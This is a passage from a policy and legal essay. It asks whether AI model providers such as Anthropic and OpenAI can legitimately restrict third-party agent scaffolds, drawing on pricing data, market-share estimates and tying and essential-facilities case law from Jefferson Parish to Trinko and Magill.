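# Can model providers legitimately restrict which agent scaffolds run their models?

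## What an agent scaffold is and how a provider can restrict it

An agent scaffold, often called a "harness", is the software that turns a language model into an agent. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. The scaffold gives it a task and a set of tools, carries out the actions the model requests, sends back the results and repeats the cycle until the task is done. Programmers are among the heaviest users of scaffolds. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the open-source OpenCode all let a model read, change and test code on a user's computer.

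Model providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run models on their own servers and sell access to them. Claude Code and Codex are their first-party scaffolds. OpenCode, a third-party scaffold, can use a Claude or GPT model only if the provider's servers accept its requests. Its makers therefore depend on their competitors for their main input. Since 2025, several providers have tightened the terms on which third-party scaffolds may use their models, for reasons that include safety, scarce computing capacity and competition.

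### One coding task, step by step

A small job illustrates how the model and scaffold divide the work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account, follows a request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The user runs Codex on their own machine.

| Step | What happens | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Codex packages its instructions, a list of tools, the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request, and sends them off | User's machine |
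| Model reply | The model processes the prompt and returns a request to run a command that prints the README | Provider's servers |
| Tool call | Codex runs the command | User's machine |
| Result and next prompt | Codex adds the file's contents to everything it sent before, and sends the whole again | User's machine |
| Repetition | The model may request further commands, and Codex runs each one | Both, in turn |
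| End | The model returns an ordinary message reporting that the diagram is in place, and Codex hands control back to the user | Provider's servers, then user's machine |

The model only produces a structured request, and other code acts on the file. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same arrangement for Claude. The code that acts on the request usually belongs to the customer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, and the model can search several times before the customer gets a reply.

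So the provider receives the whole conversation, including tool results, because the scaffold resends it with every request. The provider does not control what happens on the user's machine between requests. The scaffold determines whether a command waits for the user's consent or runs inside a sandbox (a closed-off area with limited access to files and the network). Bolin notes that even in Codex, the sandbox covers only Codex's own command tool, and tools that the user adds from elsewhere need their own protections.

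The scaffold also affects the provider's costs. Each prompt in the loop is longer than the last, but the server can reuse its earlier computation if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. Without that reuse, the computation needed to run the model grows with the square of the conversation's length rather than in proportion to it. An early version of Codex had a bug that lost this saving by changing the order in which it listed its tools partway through a conversation. A provider therefore has a reason other than competition to care how well other people's scaffolds are written.

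A model and its scaffold are nevertheless easy to separate. Codex can send its requests to any server that supports the same interface. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that some developers run Claude Code on cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI. Models can work somewhat better with their makers' tools. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with particular tool definitions, such as those for editing files, and reports that Claude uses these more reliably than a developer's own equivalents. But Anthropic publishes the definitions, so a third-party scaffold can adopt them.

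### Two ways of paying

A developer can pay for a model by usage. The provider offers an API, an interface through which outside software sends requests, and issues the developer an API key, a secret code that identifies the account. It charges for every token, a unit of text about the size of a short word, so the developer pays most of the extra cost if a scaffold uses more tokens than it needs.

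The other way is a flat monthly subscription. The user signs in, and the scaffold holds a login credential instead of a metered key. Anthropic says most paid Claude plans have one usage limit that resets every five hours and another that covers the week. A subscriber who reaches a limit can pay API rates to continue.

Much of the conflict comes from the gap between subscription and API prices. In January 2026 VentureBeat put Anthropic's Max plan at $200 a month and quoted one user's estimate that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. Flat pricing works when most subscribers stay well below their limits, and agents make that less likely. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* points out that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

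But the $1,000 estimate was for Anthropic's own scaffold. Claude Code subscribers get the same discount and can also leave an agent running for hours. A provider that cites capacity to justify excluding third-party scaffolds therefore needs to show that their users consume more than Claude Code users do, or that their usage costs more to serve. Users quoted by VentureBeat believed that third-party scaffolds led to higher consumption because Claude Code slowed it and other scaffolds did not. That is plausible, but the provider would still need usage figures to support it.

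Providers also set different limits. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) cover a "Sign in with ChatGPT" feature, which outside developers can use to let users connect their ChatGPT accounts, and some of those accounts' functions, to other tools.

### Kinds of restriction, from mild to severe

The order below is rough. It follows how much room a restriction leaves to the maker of a third-party scaffold.

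1. A higher price. The scaffold keeps working, but its users lose the subscription discount. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a blog post from July, reproduces a warning in the coding agent Pi: Anthropic bills third-party scaffold use by the token, outside the plan's limits. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) gives a different picture. According to its June update, Anthropic had paused a planned change and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. The two statements may concern different ways of connecting, but neither page settles it.

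2. A ban on subscription logins. In Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* the company forbids outside developers to offer a Claude login in their products or to route requests through their users' plan credentials. They must use API keys. For the user this has much the same effect as a higher price, with the added risk that Anthropic may enforce the rule without notice. In April 2026 Anthropic left itself room for exceptions: it could, at its discretion, let subscribers who had enabled extra usage connect certain third-party tools.

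3. Technical detection. Requests carry headers, short labels that identify the software sending them. OpenCode had been sending labels that made it look like Claude Code, and in January 2026 Anthropic tightened its systems to block such clients. Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account* now prohibits applications that misrepresent their identity. Detection turns a rule on paper into a working barrier, and it can misfire. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's filters had banned some accounts by mistake and that the company was reversing the bans.

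4. Exclusion of named competitors. Here even a customer willing to pay the full metered price gets nothing. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit the use of Claude to build competing products. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in August 2025, and staff at the AI company xAI reportedly lost the use of Claude inside Cursor, a third-party code editor, in January 2026.

5. Prior approval of intermediaries. An intermediary passes other people's requests on to a provider's model. One type, the router, chooses among models for each request, which in the view of Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, makes models interchangeable commodities. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), services that give third parties direct access to its models have needed its prior approval since 20 November 2026. An application that merely builds a model into its own features does not need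 it on that ground. Approved intermediaries must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards and look into suspected misuse, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). A firm that wins approval may lose little. The severity lies in the reach of the rule, since a whole class of businesses now depends on one company's consent.

6. A model sold only inside the provider's own product. With no API there is nothing for a third-party scaffold to connect to. In August 2026 龙, in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, described investors' warnings that Anthropic might keep its best models for its own applications. API sales were still a core business for both Anthropic and OpenAI, worth billions of dollars. A partial version of this restriction is already possible. Anthropic had deliberately weakened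 its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks for outside customers, and the two companies need not apply such limits when they use their models in their own applications.

Most of these restrictions don't work on an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run it on their own hardware. The developer has no login to withhold and no central server on which to detect an unapproved client, so its remaining means of control is the licence. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) observe in *AI Neutrality*, a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University, that heavy users of Meta's Llama and several other popular open-weight models must sign licensing agreements, and that a developer could write those terms to favour some customers over others.

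### Three meanings of "legitimate"

People who argue about these restrictions often use "legitimate" for three separate claims. The first is that a restriction is lawful because competition law permits it. The second is that safety justifies it because it reduces a real risk and a milder measure would not do as well. The third is that it is fair to those who built a business on the model, who may have had good reason to expect continued access.

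Windsurf was a coding tool that relied on Claude. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct capacity with less than a week's notice, after reports that OpenAI might buy the company. By Ramzanali and Rajan's account, Anthropic executives openly explained that they did not want to help their chief competitor, which is a commercial reason and not a safety one. The withdrawal may well have been lawful, since firms are generally free to choose their customers, but it was still hard on a business that had days to find a replacement.

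Conversely, a safety measure may address a real danger but go further than the danger requires, or apply to rivals but not to the provider's own scaffold. Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a provider may refuse to serve criminal groups or slow down spammers. They object to unreasonable discrimination between customers in similar positions, and they count the provider's own products among those customers. They want a new statute to prevent such discrimination because they find that current law often does not, so in their view a restriction can be unfair without being unlawful.

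### Market power, and one firm or several

Whether a restriction is lawful depends first on the provider's market power, meaning its ability to profitably raise prices or worsen terms even if some customers leave. A small provider that bars third-party scaffolds mostly harms itself because developers switch to other providers, but a provider that developers cannot do without can use the same rule to steer them towards its own scaffold.

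To measure that power, an authority has to define the relevant market, the group of products that buyers treat as substitutes. A common test is whether a single company selling everything in the group would profit from a small but lasting price rise, often five percent. If too many buyers would switch to something outside the group, the market is wider than first assumed. For scaffolds, the market could range from all language models to the few that professional programmers consider good enough for long coding tasks.

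Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures of business spending on model APIs in 2025: Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27, Google 21 and Meta 8. American courts have rarely found monopoly power in a firm with less than half of a market. In the European Union, a firm with a 50 percent share is normally presumed dominant, and the Commission considered dominance unlikely below 40 percent in its 2009 enforcement guidance. Anthropic's share could be higher in a market limited to coding, since coding agents drove much of its growth, and lower in one that included self-hosted open-weight models. The estimates are also old for this industry. 龙 cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $787 million to about $11.5 billion in the year to the second quarter of 2026, though revenue growth alone does not show a company's market share.

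Market shares can also mislead when they change quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had half of this market. Some experts conclude that no leader stays ahead long enough to exploit its customers. Ramzanali and Rajan respond that a series of short monopolies can be worse for application developers than an ordinary monopoly, because small leads compound quickly in a fast-changing field and the first firm to move can turn a temporary advantage into lasting control of the market. Their argument is stronger when one model is clearly ahead than when a scaffold can change models in an afternoon. Codex's configurable connection and the spread of routers suggest that switching is often technically easy, but an authority would need evidence from actual users to judge whether the replacement model does the job as well.

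The law also distinguishes one firm's decision from an agreement among rivals. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements that restrain trade, and section 2 covers monopolisation by a single firm. Articles 101 and 102 of the EU's founding treaty make a similar division. When Anthropic alone decides which scaffolds may use a Claude subscription, market power is central to any legal challenge. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to shut out the same scaffold, they could break the law even if none of them dominated the market, and a safety motive would not automatically make the agreement legal.

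Similar conduct alone does not prove an agreement. Axios expects every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually because they all face the same costs. Firms may respond to the same costs in the same way without consulting each other. An authority would look for contacts between them, or for conduct that makes sense only if each knew what the others would do. Contracts between a provider and its customers are also agreements, so section 1 can apply to them, but in those cases the court usually returns to the question of the provider's market power.

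## Tying law, 1914 to today, applied to models and scaffolds

A firm ties two products when it sells one only to buyers who also buy the other from it, or who agree not to buy the other elsewhere. Here the first product would be access to a model, and the second would be a scaffold. Congress legislated against tying in 1914, in section 3 of the Clayton Act. One target was the United Shoe Machinery Company, which leased machines to shoe factories. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 v. Hyde* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a House report that said United Shoe could take back all of its machines and wreck a factory's business if the factory installed one machine from an independent maker.

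The later cases arose mainly under section 1 of the Sherman Act, but American courts define a tie in the same way under both statutes. The D.C. Circuit, in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), listed four elements:

1. The two products are separate.
2. The seller has market power in the first product.
3. Buyers have no choice but to take the second product from the same seller.
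4. The arrangement shuts rivals out of a substantial volume of trade in the second product.

A tie that meets all four conditions is illegal "per se", meaning the court condemns it without measuring its actual effect on the market. If the per se rule does not apply, the claimant can still win under the "rule of reason", but this is much harder because the claimant must prove that the arrangement unreasonably restrained competition.

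### Separate demand and a 30 percent share

In 1977 Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist, applied to join the staff of East Jefferson Hospital in Louisiana. The board turned him down because the hospital had promised all its anaesthesia work to one firm. Hyde argued that the hospital was tying anaesthesia to the use of its operating rooms. The hospital replied that it sold a single integrated service.

On that point the Supreme Court sided with Hyde. Two things can be separate products even if each is useless without the other. They are separate if enough buyers want the second one on its own to make it efficient to sell it that way. Patients and surgeons often asked for particular anaesthetists, the hospital billed for anaesthesia separately, and only 27 percent of anaesthetists had financial relationships with hospitals.

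Hyde lost anyway, because the hospital could not force its anaesthetists on patients. About 30 percent of the parish's residents used East Jefferson, and the New Orleans area had at least 20 hospitals. The lower court had inferred market power from the fact that insured patients rarely compare prices and cannot easily judge quality. The Supreme Court accepted that this might give a hospital some market power in the abstract, but patients who wanted a different anaesthetist could still go to another hospital.

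Besides a high market share, the Court mentioned that a unique product competitors cannot offer can give a seller market power. A newly released model could be such a product. The Court was concerned about a seller using a strong first product to protect a possibly inferior second one, not about a high price for the first product in itself. In a footnote, it repeated an older rule, very important for scaffolds, that there is no tie if the buyer is free to take either product alone, even if the seller also offers them as a package.

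### Customers who have already bought

The customers in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992) had already bought an expensive machine, unlike East Jefferson's patients, who could choose again each time they needed an operation. Independent firms repaired Kodak copiers for substantially less than Kodak did. In 1985 and 1986, Kodak began selling spare parts only to customers who used its repair service or repaired their own machines. Many independents went out of business, and 18 of them sued.

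Kodak argued that competition in copiers left it with no power over parts, because customers would buy another brand if it overcharged for repairs. The Court refused to presume this. Few buyers could work out the lifetime repair costs of a copier in advance. Once bought, a copier had little resale value, and its owner's supporting materials worked only with Kodak equipment, so owners would accept some increase in repair prices before switching. Repair prices had risen, and Kodak offered no evidence that copier sales had fallen. The Court also held that a single brand's parts or repairs can be a market of their own.

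Kodak first argued that it was protecting quality, because customers might blame its machines for an independent's bad repair. The Court found that a jury could reasonably call this a pretext. Some owners preferred the independents' work, and Kodak let customers do their own repairs even though those customers were just as likely to blame the machine for their own mistakes. A model provider would face the same objection if it called third-party scaffolds unreliable but let every API customer write one.

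Kodak also accused the independents of free-riding on its investment in copiers. The Court rejected that too, because the independents had invested in repair and because forcing newcomers to enter two markets at once is itself a barrier to competition. The Court decided only that the independents were entitled to a trial, not that Kodak had broken the law.

### Microsoft in Washington and Luxembourg

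Microsoft built its browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows 98, and a trial court held that this was a per se illegal tie. The D.C. Circuit set that ruling aside and sent the claim back to be judged under the rule of reason. It thought the separate-demand test was unfair to new combinations, because the test relies on how customers bought the products before they were combined. The first carmaker to fit a starter motor would have seemed to be tying, because drivers had previously bought starter motors separately. Software firms without market power also bundled new functions into their operating systems, which suggested that customers benefited.

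When the tying claim returned to the trial court, the plaintiffs would have to prove actual harm to competition among browsers. Microsoft could then present evidence of benefits, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the harm was greater. The judges confined this exception to software that serves mainly as a platform for other firms' applications. On the same facts, the court upheld the finding that Microsoft had unlawfully maintained its operating-system monopoly, in part by preventing computer makers from removing the browser.

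Whether a model is a platform of this kind is an open question. It probably is when a provider sells it through an API so that others can build on it. The argument is weaker for a subscription that a person buys for their own use.

In 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft more than €497 million for two abuses, one of which was offering Windows only with Windows Media Player included. *The Court of First Instance essentially upholds the Commission's decision* (2007), the EU court's press release on its judgment, lists four conditions close to the American ones: dominance in the first product, two separate products, no choice to obtain the first without the second, and foreclosure of competition. Dominance requires more market power than an American tying claim does. But once the Commission had proved all four conditions, Microsoft had to justify the bundle, and it failed. Under the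 American rule of reason, the plaintiffs must ultimately show that the harm exceeds the benefit.

In 2007, the EU Court of First Instance rejected Microsoft's argument that nobody wanted an operating system without a media player. It said customers may want both products and still prefer to get them from different makers. It treated the existence of independent firms that specialise in the second product, such as RealNetworks, as serious evidence of a separate market. It made no difference to the court that Microsoft charged nothing extra for its player and let people install others.

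Because rival players were easy to download, the Commission examined the market instead of simply presuming harm. It found that Microsoft's player came with more than 90 percent of new PCs, which discouraged users and PC makers from adding another. The remedy was modest, since Microsoft could keep selling the bundle as long as it also offered a version without the player.

### Is there separate demand for scaffolds?

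Developers almost certainly want scaffolds as a product separate from models. The clearest example is Cursor, a third-party code editor. Menlo Ventures' market report *2025* (2025) says that Cursor reached $200 million in revenue before it hired any salespeople for large companies. Menlo attributes this partly to Cursor's independence from any one model maker, which let developers use new models as soon as they came out. Menlo estimates that companies spent $4 billion on AI coding tools in 2025.

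Survey data on agent platforms, a broader category than coding scaffolds, suggest the same thing. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports that 45 surveyed companies used Anthropic's platform, but only 17 of them made it their main one. Many businesses evidently use a provider's tools but build mainly on something else.

The providers' own products are further evidence, since Claude Code and Codex also work with other companies' models. The EU court drew on the similar fact that Microsoft made versions of its media player for Apple and Sun computers.

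A provider's best reply is that its model and scaffold are integrated, since Claude, for example, is trained on Anthropic's own tool definitions. But any scaffold can adopt those definitions, and it already communicates with the model through a documented interface. The reply would be stronger if a provider ran the whole agent loop on its own servers, as Anthropic does for web search. A court might then see the model and scaffold as one product, and the D.C. Circuit's worry about punishing useful combinations would apply directly.

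### Is there a condition if the API stays open?

Most tying claims against the current restrictions would be hard to win. Someone who prefers OpenCode can buy Claude by the token and never open Claude Code. Under a footnote in *Jefferson Parish*, there is no tie if the buyer can take the model alone.

The problem with that answer is price. The D.C. Circuit recognised that bundled pricing can shut out rivals just as a refusal to sell separately can. A buyer who pays the same with or without the second product has little reason to pay someone else for it. The court also described a 1984 decision in favour of IBM, which had sold a cheaper version of its operating system without the disputed program. For heavy users of Claude, by contrast, the version without the scaffold costs more. If a $200 subscription buys roughly $1,000 worth of tokens, as estimated, a heavy user would pay five times as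 much to do the same work in OpenCode, however good OpenCode was. A light user might pay less through the API than for a subscription.

The Commission argued to the EU court that coercion exists when customers lack a "realistic choice" of buying the first product alone. A fivefold price gap could plausibly leave them without that choice. But courts have separate tests for discounts and price squeezes, and would probably apply those before calling the gap a tie.

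Other restrictions fit the definition better or worse:

- A model available only inside the provider's own application is the clearest case, since the buyer cannot get one without the other.
- A ban on a named competitor is not a tie if nothing the competitor could buy would lift it. It is a refusal to deal. In *Kodak*, the Supreme Court distinguished a plain refusal to sell parts from a sale of parts on condition that the buyer also took Kodak's service.
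- OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries sets conditions about safeguards. It would become a tie if approval depended on the use of OpenAI's own scaffold.

### Does any provider have market power?

The best-known market share estimates come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. In November 2025 it surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at US companies and combined their answers with published financial data. It ranked Anthropic first, ahead of OpenAI and Google.

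Two months later, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) got a different result in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*. They surveyed 100 executives at very large companies for Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and found OpenAI well ahead. Each firm's survey favours the company it has invested in, but the results may also differ because Wang and colleagues left out startups, including the AI coding companies that use models heavily, while Menlo counted startups' applications.

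Payment records are more independent. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and pays invoices, tracks which AI companies its business customers pay. 方 (2026) reported Ramp's August figures in *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成*.

| Source | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | Share of US companies' spending on model APIs | 40% | 27% |
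| Menlo Ventures, December 2025 | The same, for coding only | 54% | 21% |
| Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | Share of large companies' spending on models | not stated | about 56% |
| 方, August 2026, from Ramp data | Share of US businesses that pay the company | 43.5% | 39.7% |

The Ramp percentages count customers rather than money, and one business can pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), an analysis of Ramp data from November, found that 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the two companies' revenue. In Ramp's August figures on token purchases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 23 percent of spending and Anthropic's Fable 5 took 11.4 percent, though Anthropic had more paying customers.

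The 2025 shares also describe a much smaller market. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts companies' AI spending at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's total. An authority could demand sales records instead of relying on these estimates. Outsiders had little besides estimates in August, when Kitson (2026) noted in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that neither company published its finances. Anthropic has since gone public, which should give outsiders better data.

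Forty percent is more than East Jefferson Hospital had, but the Supreme Court did not say how much would be enough. A 54 percent share of coding would make market power considerably easier to find, and it is above the level at which EU law normally presumes dominance. The dispute is therefore largely about whether coding models are a separate market. Menlo offers some support for the view that they are. It found that coding users are fairly insensitive to price and willing to pay more for performance, as customers are when they see no good substitute.

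#### The case that power is weak

By Menlo's estimate, Anthropic's share of API spending was 12 percent in 2023, and OpenAI lost nearly half of its share over the next two years. A leader whose customers cannot easily leave does not usually lose share that fast. Among Ramp's customers, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in May 2026, by 41 percent to 39, and by August OpenAI was gaining again. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) concludes from these data that businesses move easily from one lab to another as models, prices and data requirements change.

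Large companies also keep several suppliers. Wang and colleagues found that 81 percent used or were testing three or more model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. A company that already has contracts with three providers can move work away from one that worsens its terms.

The *Kodak* argument about lock-in does not fit individual subscribers well. They have not bought a machine, and if they leave, they lose mostly the rest of a paid term and some familiarity. A third-party scaffold makes leaving even easier, because the user can keep the scaffold and change the model.

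#### The case that power is real

A company's use of several models does not prove that the models are substitutes. Wang and colleagues say companies use several because the models have different strengths, with OpenAI ahead in general chatbots and customer support and Anthropic ahead in software development. A company with three suppliers may trust only one of them with its code.

Leadership has also lasted longer in coding than in the market as a whole. According to Menlo, Anthropic led the coding rankings almost without interruption for 18 months from June 2024, and its share of coding rose from 42 to 54 percent in the last six months of that period. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the model led most major evaluations but trailed Anthropic on the main coding benchmark. Anthropic released a stronger model a week later. This fits Ramzanali and Rajan's argument about successive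 short monopolies, except that in coding one firm held most of them.

Lock-in may also be growing among companies. Wang and colleagues report rising switching costs, and many OpenAI customers stay with older models because these work well enough. A business that has tested and adjusted its product for one model has more to lose by switching than a subscriber does.

Large customers may not protect small ones. Kodak argued that its sophisticated buyers would keep prices down for everyone, but the Supreme Court doubted this because a seller can offer those buyers separate terms. In Kharazian's data, the top 1 percent of firms spend a median of $10,200 per employee on AI each month, while the median firm spends $16.32. A model provider can likewise negotiate with those top firms and still change the rules for everyone else.

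The D.C. Circuit faced a version of this dispute when Microsoft said that firms in its market win temporary dominance through innovation and soon lose it. The judges replied that this did not appreciably change their task, and they upheld the finding of monopoly. But they conceded that a remedy could come too late, because six years had passed since the first conduct at issue and computing changes quickly.

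On these figures, no provider clearly has market power in language models generally. Anthropic plausibly had it in coding at the end of 2025. Whether it still does depends on coding revenue in 2026 and on how many programmers left Anthropic when a rival's model improved.

### The effect on other scaffolds

Buyers spend $4 billion a year on coding tools, so a tie by a leading provider could easily affect enough trade to meet the American threshold. Under the rule of reason, a claimant would also need evidence that third-party scaffolds lost users or investment because of the restriction, which may be hard to find. In January 2026 Wang and colleagues still ranked Microsoft's GitHub Copilot first among coding tools in large companies, ahead of the model providers' own scaffolds. No provider has a position like that of Windows, which ran on nine out of ten new PCs. The damage is more likely to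 show among individual subscribers, for whom losing a flat rate matters most.

The stronger theory of harm may concern competition among models rather than among scaffolds. Netscape's browser worried Microsoft because programs written for it could run on any operating system, which would have made Windows easier to replace. A scaffold that works with every model similarly makes each model easier to replace. Menlo attributes much of Anthropic's gain in coding to the popularity of Claude Code, so a rule that steers programmers towards Claude Code may also protect sales of Claude. In the United States, that would be a monopoly maintenance claim under section 2 of the Sherman Act, and the claimant would have to prove monopoly power, which is more than a tying claim requires.

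## Essential facilities and the duty to deal, 1912 to 2025

A competitor that a provider bars by name cannot challenge the ban as a tie, so it has to argue that the provider owes it access. This is harder to argue because competition law generally lets a firm acting alone choose its customers. American and European courts have made exceptions for a few owners of facilities that rivals could not do without, such as railway bridges, power lines and local telephone wires. A scaffold maker would have to show that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models on sale, is also indispensable.

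### Bridges and power lines

In the early twentieth century, 24 railways met at St. Louis, but none ran through the city. About half ended on the Illinois bank of the Mississippi, and traffic crossed the river by ferry or over two toll bridges with short connecting lines at either end. From 1889, a group of railways bought up these links through a joint company, the Terminal Railroad Association, which eventually controlled all three formerly competing systems. When the government sued, 14 railways owned the company, and each could veto a new member.

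In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court found this arrangement illegal. The owners' lawyers admitted that other railways used the terminals because they could not afford to build any. These railways apparently paid the same charges as the owners, but no contract entitled them to those rates. The Court said that railways could ordinarily build terminals for their own exclusive use, and anyone they excluded could build others. It ruled against the owners largely because the river and hills at St. Louis made building other terminals impossible.

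The government asked the Court to break up the company, but the Court preferred to keep a single efficient system and open it to other railways. It gave the owners 90 days to propose a plan that would admit any railway as an equal partner and let railways that did not join use the terminals at a cost as close as possible to what the owners paid. A district court would settle disputes, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railway rates, kept its power over the charges.

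The owners were competitors acting together, so the decision is a limited guide to cases where one firm acts alone. It would apply more directly if several model providers ran a shared approval scheme for scaffolds and each held a veto.

Otter Tail Power, a single firm, sold electricity at retail to the village of Elbow Lake, Minnesota, for years. In 1966 the villagers voted to run their own distribution system, according to *Towns of Alexandria Minnesota v. Federal Power Commission*, a later case about the same utility. Otter Tail then refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry over its lines the power they could have bought from a federal agency and from cooperatives. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a finding that the utility had refused such towns solely to protect its monopoly. Otter Tail objected that forced connections might harm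 its service to the public, but the Court answered that the trial judge could adjust the order if that happened.

Elbow Lake had set up its own generating plant in the meantime, so Otter Tail's refusal could be illegal even if a town was not completely dependent on the company.

### The four elements in MCI

The Disruptive Competition Project's *Antitrust in 60 Seconds* traces the name "essential facilities" to a D.C. Circuit decision of 1977. Perhaps the clearest statement of the doctrine came six years later, in the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983). MCI carried long-distance calls between cities by microwave. To reach its customers' telephones it needed AT&T's local wires, and AT&T refused the connections for certain services. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, set out what a claimant in this position has to prove:

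1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI proved all four elements. A second local network would have needed millions of miles of cable, and regulators would not have authorised such a wasteful project. AT&T showed no legitimate business or technical reason for its refusal. The court observed that MCI was not asking for preferential treatment, and cited an older case in which an owner could turn applicants away for lack of space or because their finances were unsound. A model provider short of computing capacity would want to rely on the exception for lack of space.

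AT&T had also behaved badly in April 1974, after another appeals court lifted an order that had forced it to connect MCI. The court ruled on 15 April, and the next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice, although the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the industry's regulator, was about to rule on the dispute. A week later the FCC ordered AT&T to provide the connections.

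AT&T's main defence was that it had honestly believed regulation did not require the interconnections MCI wanted. The Seventh Circuit accepted that such a belief could excuse a refusal if the carrier had a reasonable basis for it at the time and acted on "concrete, articulable concerns for the public interest", but the jury had not believed AT&T. Unlike a carrier, a model provider has no statutory duty to weigh the public interest, so it could use this defence only by analogy. The standard is still sensible for judging safety claims.

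Critics disliked the test from early on. *The Essential Facilities Doctrine*, a law review article, calls it circular, because one must already believe that a facility is essential before applying the four elements. It quotes the antitrust scholar Phillip Areeda, who asked whether we want to assume that everything we have is "up for grabs". The circularity objection seems overstated, because a court can find out what a duplicate would cost, and whether anyone has built one, without first deciding that the original is essential. Areeda's worry about where sharing would stop is harder to answer.

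### Aspen Skiing and Trinko

The best American precedent for a scaffold maker barred from a model is a dispute over a joint ski-lift ticket in Aspen, Colorado. In 1962 three competing companies there introduced a six-day ticket that was good on any of their mountains. By the late 1970s the Aspen Skiing Company owned three of Aspen's four mountains, and Highlands owned the other. Aspen Skiing offered to keep the joint ticket only if Highlands accepted a fixed 12.5 percent of the revenue, considerably less than its historical average. An Aspen Skiing director admitted that he had argued for an offer Highlands could not accept.

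Highlands then tried to assemble a package of its own by buying the company's lift tickets at full retail price. The company also refused this. "We will not support our competition," one of its officials explained. Highlands' share of skiing at Aspen fell from 20.5 percent to 11 percent in four years.

In *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award of $7.5 million to Highlands without deciding whether the essential facilities doctrine applied (Bouknight, 1985, *Aspen Skiing Co. v Aspen Highlands Skiing*). The Court relied instead on Aspen Skiing's conduct. The company had ended a joint ticket that began among competitors and lasted for years, while still taking part in similar tickets at other resorts. It had also turned away full-price sales, from which the jury could infer that it hoped to gain later from a weaker rival. Its justifications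 were weak. It said that use of a joint ticket could not be monitored properly, but it counted skiers to divide revenue among its own mountains. It also said that Highlands' service was inferior, but the joint ticket had let skiers judge that for themselves.

The Supreme Court narrowed this opening nineteen years later in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon to let rival telephone companies use its local network in New York, and Verizon had handled their orders badly. A law firm that bought its service from one of those rivals sued, and the Court rejected the claim. Because Verizon had never chosen to sell these services to rivals, the Court could infer nothing about its motives from its reluctance. The Aspen company, by contrast, had dealt with its rival voluntarily and then refused to sell to it even at the retail price. The Court placed *Aspen*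 at or near the outer boundary of liability under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

In *Trinko*, the Court also declined to endorse the essential facilities doctrine. According to the Disruptive Competition Project, observers had believed until then that the Court supported it. The justices saw no need "either to recognize it or to repudiate it", and added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access. The Federalist Society summarizes the decision as declining to make a new exception to the rule that businesses need not aid competitors. An American claimant would therefore do better to show that its case resembles *Aspen* than to rely on the doctrine's four elements alone.

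### Magill, Bronner and Android Auto

In the 1980s the broadcasters serving Ireland each published a weekly guide to their own programmes and used copyright to stop a magazine, *Magill TV Guide*, from publishing a combined one. In *Magill* (1995), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld a European Commission order to license the listings. The magazine could get them nowhere else, the refusal blocked a new product that viewers wanted, and the broadcasters had no good reason for keeping the market in guides to themselves. A scaffold that works with many models offers a similar convenience, but it can do useful work with one good model, unlike a complete guide, which needs every channel's listings.

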